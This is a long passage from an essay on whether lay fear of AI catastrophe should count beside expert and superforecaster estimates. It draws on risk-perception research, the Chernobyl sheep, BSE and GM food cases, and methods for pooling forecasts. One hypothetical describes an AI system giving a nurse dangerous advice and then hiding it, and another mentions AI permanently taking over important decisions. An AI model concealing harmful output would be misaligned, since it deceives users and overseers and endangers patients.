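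Counting expected deaths doesn't clearly justify calm, either. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which implies at least 16 million or 80 million expected deaths. Spread over the rest of the century, that is roughly 220,000 or 1.1 million deaths a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If the higher forecast is right, an official who counts only expected deaths should take an AI catastrophe about as seriously as road accidents, and some of the error would lie with people who aren't worried at all.

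### Fear as an expression of values

In 1982 Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas suggested that the underlying dispute in arguments about risk was over who has the right to decide and who gets the benefits and the dangers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein replied that understanding how people think about risk could still inform policy, even if it couldn't settle every question.

*Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 criticism of Sunstein that Slovic wrote with Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and John Gastil, argues that people's ideas about how society should work shape which dangers they believe in. People who value equality and community readily accept that an industry is dangerous. People who value private enterprise or established authority tend to doubt it, because accepting the danger would invite restrictions on things they admire. On this view, officials who dismiss a fear as irrational are often taking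 sides in a dispute about values while claiming only to correct a mistake.

A voter might think that AI will probably end humanity and also that a few billionaires are gaining far too much power. The second belief is a political judgment that no forecaster can overrule, and officials who responded only with a lecture on probability would be ignoring what bothers her. If the government took over the AI companies and ran them for everyone's benefit, that might satisfy her objection to private power, but it would not make the AI systems safer. If she then lowered her estimate of the chance of extinction, her earlier estimate would have reflected her opinion of the owners. Her objection to concentrated power deserves a hearing in debates about ownership and regulation, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

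In *Misfearing*, Sunstein similarly replies that people can't investigate most dangers for themselves, so they adopt the beliefs of those they trust, who usually share their values. A belief can spread through a group this way even if it is false.

### What emotions might notice

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends emotion on different grounds. She argues that feelings such as sympathy and indignation help people notice moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out. Two projects might have the same expected death toll, but one endangers only volunteers who share in the profits, while the other endangers people who never agreed and will gain nothing. Someone who is angry only about the second has noticed a real difference. Roeser accepts that emotions can be mistaken and that people should reflect on them.

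In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, gave people a possible reason for this kind of anger. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A reader wouldn't need her own forecast to be indignant that a company was running such a risk with her life without asking her, because she could rely on Hubinger's.

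Roeser's account explains this reaction better than Sunstein's does. It works less well as a guide to which reactions to trust. People have felt the same indignation about fluoride in drinking water, which is far less dangerous but was also added without asking each person. They are right that nobody asked them, but their anger seems a poor way to tell a 10% risk of death from a negligible one. The anger can also be absent when it is needed. Future generations can't consent to anything, yet few people get upset on their behalf.

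Fear is a reaction to danger and is mistaken if the danger is slight, but people who estimate the danger accurately can still be indignant that they didn't consent to it. Polls on how "concerned" people are measure fear and indignation together.

### The warnings of September 2026 and the party gap

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to pace improvements in AI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

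Sjöberg's finding would lead us to expect someone in Hubinger's job to play down the risk he manages. He did the opposite, perhaps because people who already believe in the danger are more likely to choose that job.

Public fear of AI also rose between 2023 and 2026 among liberals, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about AI ending humanity went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. After the warnings, from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

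The September warnings can't fully explain the gap between the parties, because it had begun to open earlier. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. But when Clearer Thinking combined 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, it found no significant effect of politics on the total.

SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings raised public fear. In October 2025, it notes, 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while in Public First's poll just after the warnings, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The rise may be real, but a risk can be moderate without being likely, so the second question could have produced a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

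Kahan's account fits the party gap fairly well. In 2023 fear of AI extinction was not a partisan issue. It became one as a Republican president dismissed the danger and leading progressives such as Bernie Sanders took it up. The focus groups in July, where the company heads' warnings persuaded liberals and not conservatives, show the same pattern on a small scale. But liberals' basic values are unlikely to have changed much in three years. Who they heard talking about extinction and whether they trusted those people probably did change, which fits Sunstein's reply at least as well as Kahan's account.

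A liberal who became more worried after hearing Hubinger may have made no error. Hubinger knows far more about AI than she does and had little to gain by alarming people about his employer's product. But her fear then adds nothing to what a decision-maker could learn from Hubinger directly, and this is still true if many other people became worried because they heard him too.

Conservatives' unchanged views can't simply count as independent evidence of safety either, since some conservatives may have been following the president. The 44% who were concerned anyway are more interesting, because their fear contradicts the view of the leader most of them support. It might come from their own experience, or from remembering the warnings that AI researchers and executives made in 2023.

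Lay fear would be useful as separate evidence if it came from things experts hadn't seen, as when a nurse watches an AI system give dangerous advice and then hide it. To check, pollsters could ask worried people what first made them worry and whether they had heard the September warnings. They could also interview the same people before and after the next prominent warning. If fear rose only among those who had heard it, most of the new fear would have come from the experts.

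## When outsiders have corrected experts

People without formal qualifications have sometimes noticed things that official experts missed. Sociologists often cite the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

### The sheep farmers and the scientists

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering sheep. It said the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. Wynne (1992) reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that 150 farms were still under restrictions years later.

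The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile. Grass kept absorbing it, so the lambs took in more caesium every time they grazed.

The scientists, not the farmers, discovered this mistake, working it out over the next two years because the radiation readings stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. So other scientists already had at least some of the missing knowledge about soil.

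Scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect the sheep, so they fenced some into treated plots. The farmers, who knew sheep, warned that animals used to roaming open hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew there was very little of this grass and that the lambs would strip it within days.

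Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant where the authorities had covered up the extent of a fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium, about 2 to 1 in fallout from Chernobyl and 10 to 1 in material from Sellafield, proved that the plant was not the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

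The farmers were therefore right to doubt the scientists' certainty, but someone still had to measure how much caesium had come from each source.

Wynne interviewed the farmers after the official predictions had failed, so hindsight may have made their doubts sound sharper than they had been. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that includes the sheep study, says the local people interviewed for the book had great difficulty understanding the science.

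### Experience without certificates

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to calling the farmers' knowledge "lay expertise". In their view, the farmers were experts who had long experience of hill sheep but no certificates. Such people form small specialist groups, so the case doesn't show that the general public has expertise.

The two sociologists distinguish "contributory" expertise, enough to add something to a field, from "interactional" expertise, enough to hold a useful conversation with the people who work in it. The farmers could have contributed, but they couldn't put their points in the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn theirs. AIDS activists in San Francisco got further with medical researchers because they learned the language of clinical trials.

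Collins and Evans also distinguish having expertise from having a stake. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have owned the sheep and borne the losses, but only the farmers would have known that fenced sheep lose condition.

People can see something happen without having the experience to judge what it shows. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who wasn't convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and removed the rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced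 the flask. Few viewers could have known that these changes mattered.

### British beef

BSE, or mad cow disease, became an epidemic in British cattle because the industry put animal protein in their feed. Officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that isn't known to infect people. They took precautions in case they were wrong, while repeatedly telling the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans. By the time an official inquiry reported in 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying from the human form of BSE.

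The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government had not lied about BSE. Officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

The reassurance left out two important facts. Scientists began to take the risk to humans much more seriously after a cat became infected, according to the BBC, but nobody told the public that their assessment had changed. Some statements that beef was safe also omitted that this depended on people following the precautions, the BSE Inquiry found. Enforcement was often poor, and the government hadn't even told the people enforcing the precautions that human lives might depend on them.

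Nobody knew that BSE could infect people, but worried shoppers could notice that officials gave the same reassurance whenever somebody raised a new concern. A reassurance that stays the same whatever scientists discover contains very little information. Someone who gave up beef in 1990 had decided, without making a better forecast than the government's scientists, that a small chance of a fatal disease was a good enough reason to buy chicken.

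The inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers, though there were pressures in that direction. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) says that the government's expert committee, which was supposed only to give advice, came close to making policy and gave the impression of supporting the beef market. In a parliamentary debate published in Hansard (2001), an MP said that the political desire for deregulation had made enforcement worse, and that the government hadn't trusted the public to understand uncertainty. Experts and officials can evidently mislead people without being corrupt, if they think a danger is remote and fear causing panic.

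### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food became controversial in Britain soon after the BSE announcement. Collins and Evans mention a 1996 study that predicted the controversy a year or two before it happened. In a follow-up study, people were more positive about mobile phones than about GM food, which suggests that they objected to particular features of the GM food industry rather than to new technology in general.

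The fear that genetically engineered food is unsafe to eat has not held up. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food. Among other things, the reviewers compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten such food for about twenty years, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten much less.

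The people who feared GM food did know some relevant facts. British officials had recently been wrong about beef, and the companies selling the new crops stood to profit. But these facts were about the people who said the food was safe, not about the food itself.

Suppose you think a new food has a 1% chance of being harmful. You believe that experts call a safe food safe 99% of the time and make the mistake of calling a harmful one safe 10% of the time. If they say this one is safe, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.1%:

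(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001

If you then learn that the company pays these experts to call everything safe, their statement is worthless as evidence, and your estimate should go back to 1%. It shouldn't go above 1%, because the experts would have said the same about a harmless food. People who discover that an expert is biased often mistakenly conclude that the opposite of what the expert said is true.

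The mistake can be harmful. Giving up beef did a shopper little harm, but Collins and Evans note that around 2002 fewer British parents were having their children vaccinated against measles because the vaccine was alleged to be linked to autism, a link almost no scientists believed in.

The food safety reviews also don't answer every objection to GM crops. Laboratories can test whether a particular modified potato damages rats' stomachs, but Collins and Evans doubt that scientists will settle the crops' long-term ecological effects in the foreseeable future, because ecosystems are too complicated to model accurately. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like the ecological question, so there may be no later review to show who was right.

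### What made outsiders worth listening to

| | Sheep farming | BSE | GM food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did outsiders have relevant first-hand knowledge? | Yes, of sheep and grazing | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| What did official advice leave out? | How hill farms work | That safety depended on enforcement | Mostly concerns other than food safety |
| Did experts or their sponsors have an interest in the answer? | Farmers suspected so | Partly | Yes, in the case of company scientists |
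| Did a narrow group dominate the advice? | Yes, ecologists felt ignored | Yes, one committee had great influence | Not by the time of the 2016 review |
| Were the outsiders right? | About sheep, and partly about Sellafield | To distrust the reassurance | Not about food safety |

Only first-hand knowledge, among these advantages, showed what the right answer was. The farmers could say what would happen to a fenced sheep, and why. We have good reason to check experts' work if they have left out a question, have a stake in the answer or all come from one small group, but the check may show that they were right. Experts with a stake in the answer were involved in the GM case too, and the public was still wrong about the food.

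Three cases can't show how often outsiders are right, especially since people like to retell stories in which outsiders were right. Collins and Evans list several cases in which outsiders were wrong. Campaigners in the United States supported laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that the country's drug regulator called a hoax. Greenpeace stopped the disposal of an oil platform, the Brent Spar, and later admitted that its scientific assessment had been wrong.

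### Who has local knowledge of an AI catastrophe

Nobody has first-hand experience of an AI system that can kill a tenth of humanity. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on a later book by the same two sociologists, lists three signs of expertise: credentials, a track record and experience. Experience is the best of these, though it doesn't guarantee competence. AI researchers have an advantage over lay people because they have experience of the systems that exist now. But that experience only partly prepares them to judge what much more powerful systems would do.

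Using a chatbot every day doesn't make up for this. Like the people who watched the train crash, users see the result but not the conditions that produced it. They can't tell from a polite answer how the system would behave with more power or less supervision.

Some people with no expertise in AI have relevant experience, because a catastrophe would have to happen through something, such as a power grid, a laboratory or a hospital system. LEAP's forecasters most often expected serious AI accidents to involve critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. AI researchers might, for example, see a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down most of a country's grid. Knowing little about grids, they guess that the power would then have a 5% chance of staying off for months, which makes the chance of a months-long blackout 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05). An engineer who has restarted a grid after a storm tells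 them that the second figure should be 20%, because the spare transformers they are counting on don't exist. The chance is now 2%. Her correction changes the result as much as quadrupling the chance of an attack would. Her experience could also have lowered the estimate, for example if she knew that operators could restore the power by hand within a week.

An opinion poll of a thousand adults might include one or two people like her, and they would have almost no effect on the median. Pollsters would also ask her about the end of humanity, on which she has no special knowledge, instead of about transformers. To hear from people in the sheep farmers' position, researchers have to seek them out and ask about their own work.

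People without specialist knowledge can still judge how experts behave. Wynne lists seven things that lay people consider when deciding whether to believe scientists, including whether their predictions come true, whether they use other people's knowledge, whether they accept criticism and admit mistakes, and who employs them. Checking these takes little technical training. On AI, the results are mixed. Both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on the XPT's benchmarks, but the institute that ran the tournament published the errors. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which was much franker than what the government's scientists told the Cumbrian farmers.

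Lay people can also notice what a question leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe by deaths within five years, so its definition excludes a future in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently take over every important decision. This is a real gap, and someone can point it out without knowing how likely such a future is.

### Who was asked

The choice of experts can affect an estimate as much as the choice of question. In the XPT, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, which could have raised the experts' median estimate.

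Suppose, as an extreme case, that 42 of 100 experts belong to the movement and that every one of them gives a higher estimate than all of the other 58. Only 8 of those 58 would then give estimates above the median for the whole group, so the median would be a very poor guide to the typical view outside the movement. The real groups surely overlapped much more, so the movement's effect on the median must have been smaller.

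In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger described two selection effects in the forecasting tournament. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. And three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, the true gap between the two groups would be wider than the one the tournament measured, because it lost some of the most worried experts and some of the least worried superforecasters.

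Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, because the tournament's results resembled those of earlier expert surveys. This is only moderately reassuring, since the earlier surveys may have attracted the same sort of people. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is better evidence that the experts' concern doesn't come only from effective altruists, because its respondents had published at leading AI venues and their median estimates were still 5% or 10%.

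Self-selection also affects who becomes an expert. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety than people who think the idea is silly, so a survey of safety researchers will find a lot of concern even if the arguments for it are weak.

### Money and forecasts

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so many of their experts would lose money if a government stopped AI development. This gives them a reason to play down the danger. They also have a reason to exaggerate how powerful AI will become, because that attracts investors. Safety researchers depend on funders who believe that the danger is serious. Since anyone can find a motive for either side, we learn little by pointing to motives. We need to know whether people with different interests make different forecasts.

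In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of AI progress from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the groups largely expect the same future. This is some evidence against the simple view that industry staff believe whatever suits their employers.

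The survey doesn't rule out a narrower bias. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). Also, the comparisons were about progress, and a person could forecast test scores honestly while underestimating the danger of their own company's product. Pew found a difference of this kind in attitudes, with experts at private companies more confident than experts at universities that companies would use AI responsibly.

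The people with the most money at stake made unusual forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The median expert on LEAP's panel expected much slower progress. On mathematics, at least, Amodei's forecast has been closer than the panel's, since AI has already helped to solve two Millennium Prize Problems, even though it was reasonable to suspect him of talking up his company.

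### Cremer and Kemp's challenge to the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk while working at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that specialised in it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a small and unusual group has defined the danger for everyone else.

Cremer and Kemp concentrate on what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its influential early definition of existential catastrophe, from Nick Bostrom, includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree. They say the approach also relies on total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total wellbeing. They cite a survey in which fewer than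 a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader family of theories it belongs to.

They also write that most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires provided much of its money. By December 2021 one funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

They think these values affect the advice, because if technological stagnation counts as a catastrophe, banning a dangerous technology also looks dangerous. They point out that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having, to recruit people with more varied views, and to put policy proposals to assemblies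 of ordinary citizens.

A defender of the field can reply that the criticism of the definition doesn't apply to most of the forecasts that matter here. The XPT and LEAP asked about mass death and extinction, and estimating deaths doesn't require utilitarian views. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their objection is much stronger against estimates of "existential risk" that include lost technological potential, such as Ord's figure of one in six for the next century. They say journalists have repeatedly mistaken that figure for a chance of extinction.

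A small, well-paid group can be unrepresentative of the public and still be right. Cardiologists are such a group, and most people trust them about hearts. But cardiologists find out fairly quickly when a treatment doesn't work. People who forecast extinction get no such feedback, so an error they all share could last for decades. A narrow range of backgrounds is therefore a more serious problem among these forecasters than among cardiologists.

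Cremer and Kemp answer the objection that these are only academics exploring ideas by pointing to the academics' influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General had discussed existential risks, and Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister of Britain.

Some might also worry that the public would ignore remote dangers. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many people complain the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. This answers the charge of complacency well, but the GM case also shows that a cautious public can be wrong about where the danger lies. Cremer and Kemp also claim that including more people would make forecasts more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the public's poor results on the XPT questions.

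One of their complaints, that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, has become less fair since 2021. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were publicly supporting a slower pace. In a survey that year, more than half of the AI researchers who responded wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Their advice about recruiting different people would be easy to try. Before its next survey on catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute could show the draft questions to a few dozen grid engineers, emergency planners, nurses and laboratory technicians, and ask which assumptions about their work were wrong. It could then give half of its experts the corrected background and the other half the original. If the two halves gave the same forecasts, the outsiders' corrections would have made little difference. If the forecasts differed, the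 institute would know which facts its experts had been missing.

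## Combining lay and expert probabilities

A decision-maker calculating the expected loss from an AI catastrophe needs a single probability. If lay people, experts and superforecasters give her different probabilities, she can pool them, or combine them using a stated formula. She must choose a weight for each group and a method of averaging. Arguments about lay opinion are mostly about the weights, but the method of averaging can matter more.

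### Two ways to average

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. For three groups whose weights add up to 1, it is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, *o* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The pool is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that the most natural way to think of this is as an ordinary average of their logarithms:

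log *o* = *w*₁ log *o*₁ + *w*₂ log *o*₂ + *w*₃ log *o*₃

Converting the result back with *p* = *o* ÷ (1 + *o*) gives the pooled probability.

In the XPT, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, and the college graduates in the public survey said 2%. With equal weights, the linear pool is

(0.38% + 3% + 2%) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8%

For the logarithmic pool, the odds are 0.0038, 0.0309 and 0.0204, and their geometric mean is

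∛(0.0038 × 0.0309 × 0.0204) ≈ 0.0134

which is a probability of about 1.3%. The two methods nearly agree.

But the same graduates said 1 in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". If we replace their 2% with that figure and keep the weights and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts the same, the linear pool falls to 1.1% and the logarithmic pool falls to 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,300.

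The next table varies the public's weight and splits the rest equally between the other two groups:

| Public's weight | Linear, public says 2% | Logarithmic, public says 2% | Linear, public says 1 in 30 million | Logarithmic, public says 1 in 30 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| One-tenth | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| One-third | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.016% |

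If the public's answer is 2%, giving lay people a third of the weight instead of none barely changes the combined estimate. If it is 1 in 30 million, the linear pool changes only moderately, but giving the public a tenth of the weight cuts the logarithmic pool by more than two-thirds. A decision-maker should therefore choose a question format and a pooling rule before debating how much weight lay people deserve.

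The two rules differ this much because a tiny probability has a very large negative logarithm. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%, for which the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%. A single forecaster who answers zero brings the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the others say. The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because no group, however confident and well informed, can bring it close to zero while another group says 3%.

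### When each rule is correct

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule produces the right probability. Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. A decision-maker who thinks that either the experts or the superforecasters have the right picture of AI, and that each is equally likely, should therefore use the linear pool of their forecasts, 1.7%.

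If the forecasters have separate evidence about the same thing, neither average is correct. Suppose two people both start from a 1% chance of extinction, study entirely different evidence, and each arrive at 3%. Each person's evidence roughly triples the odds, so someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the original odds by about nine, which gives a probability of nearly 9%. Both averages would still be 3%, because an average can't go outside the range of the numbers it combines.

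If the two people had instead read the same report, 3% would be the right answer, and multiplying would count the report twice. Tammet and colleagues show that the logarithmic pool is exact when forecasters repeat the same evidence. It is also exact when two forecasters both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, because halving each forecaster's log-odds and adding the results corrects the exaggeration.

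Forecasting researchers sometimes push a pooled forecast further from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. This improved scores in the tournaments that Tammet and colleagues cite, but it could make extinction forecasts less accurate. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would turn the 1.3% into about 0.16%. That adjustment assumes that someone with no evidence should start at 50%. If they should start at 1% instead, the pooled forecast is slightly above the starting point, and pushing it further away by the same factor would raise it to about 1.5%. There is no agreed starting point for the extinction of humanity by a new technology, so it isn't even clear which way the correction should go.

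### Weights that forecasters earn

The weights can be based on measured performance instead of the decision-maker's opinion of each group. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the person running the exercise does or will soon learn them.

In *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), a typical panel has 11 experts and 14 test questions. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over 14 questions, the truth should fall outside her range once or twice. If it falls outside seven times, her calibration score will be close to zero. The method also scores how informative she is, because anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges. Her weight is proportional to the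 product of the two scores, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that an expert who does badly enough gets no weight.

When Cooke averaged the experts' middle estimates in 49 of these panels, the typical error was more than a thousand times the true value, because a few wild guesses dominated the average. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights cut the error to 3.8 times the true value, and using the earned weights cut it to 2.2 times. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions instead of averaging middle estimates, and a smaller part came from the weights.

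*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that some early evidence for the method came from the same test questions used to set the weights, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. Cooke says the earned weights also do better on questions that weren't used to set them.

A researcher who wanted to use the method for AI catastrophe would have to find suitable test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions from the same field as the real ones, preferably about events that haven't happened yet. Finding questions from the same field is sometimes easy. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used test questions about past changes in food prices and real questions about future ones. But there are no past human extinctions to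 ask about, and asking about other very unlikely events wouldn't help much. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger pointed out that if researchers ask about a set of one-in-a-billion events, probably none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was closer.

Questions about AI progress have answers, but they test a different skill from judging catastrophic risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried Cooke's method on language models and found that a single weight for each model works well when the model's performance is fairly stable across subjects. People's performance wasn't stable in the XPT, where the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

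A decision-maker could use the XPT scores anyway. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and the public was much less accurate, so the public would get almost no weight and the pools would be 1.7% (linear) and 1.1% (logarithmic). If she used only the four AI benchmark questions, and weighted experts and superforecasters by the average probability each group had given to what happened, experts would get 72% of the weight and the pools would be 2.3% and 1.7%. The choice of test questions changes the result by less than a factor of two, but the data don't show that either choice is right, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

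### Why a thousand people can count as three

Averaging many forecasts reduces error only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between two people's errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If one person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* people has an error variance of

*v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] ÷ *n*

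If their errors were unrelated, the variance would be *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be worth as much as the actual group:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the errors of 1,000 people correlate at 0.3, the effective number of independent people is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. For ten such people, it is 2.7. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation, so polling the entire country would still give no more than 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low".

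A poll's margin of error doesn't account for errors that respondents share. If the whole country has watched the same films and heard the same warnings, even a perfect census would contain the shared error.

The problem affects experts too. In Cooke's panels, the average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that level, the 80 experts in the XPT would count as about 2.5 independent judgments, slightly fewer than the 912 graduates would at a correlation of 0.3. Agreement within either group is therefore much weaker evidence than the group's size suggests. The effective number measures how much a group gains from its size, not how good each member's judgment is, so it doesn't show that the graduates are the better guide.

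Better weighting doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence. By a rough estimate, ten human judges on the same kinds of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

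These figures come from many questions with known answers, which are needed to measure a correlation between errors. Nobody knows *r* for extinction. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) modeled a person who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best worst-case result. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that person should use only one source. This standard is very cautious and assumes that the person knows which source is good, but the result shows that adding a group's opinion isn't automatically safe.

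### 241 models that say about 10%

A recent study of language models is an example of agreement that means little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the direct question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

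These 241 forecasts average 10.2%, and treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is not credible. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimation problems and found correlations of around 0.65 between different models' errors. If the 241 models' errors were that closely correlated, their forecasts would be worth about one and a half independent ones.

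The researchers who answered the same question disagreed far more than the models did, with answers from 0% to 100%. Their linear pool is their mean, 16.2%, while their median was 5%. Their logarithmic pool is undefined because the answers include both 0% and 100%. The models' narrow range could lead a user to think that experts agree when they are deeply divided. If a lay person checks her opinion against three chatbots and gets 10% from each, the answers are probably based on the same surveys and so are not three independent estimates.

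### Majorities and diverse groups

People who argue that large groups of ordinary people judge well often cite the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one-half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that a majority vote gives the right answer rises toward certainty as the group grows.

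If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that percentage.

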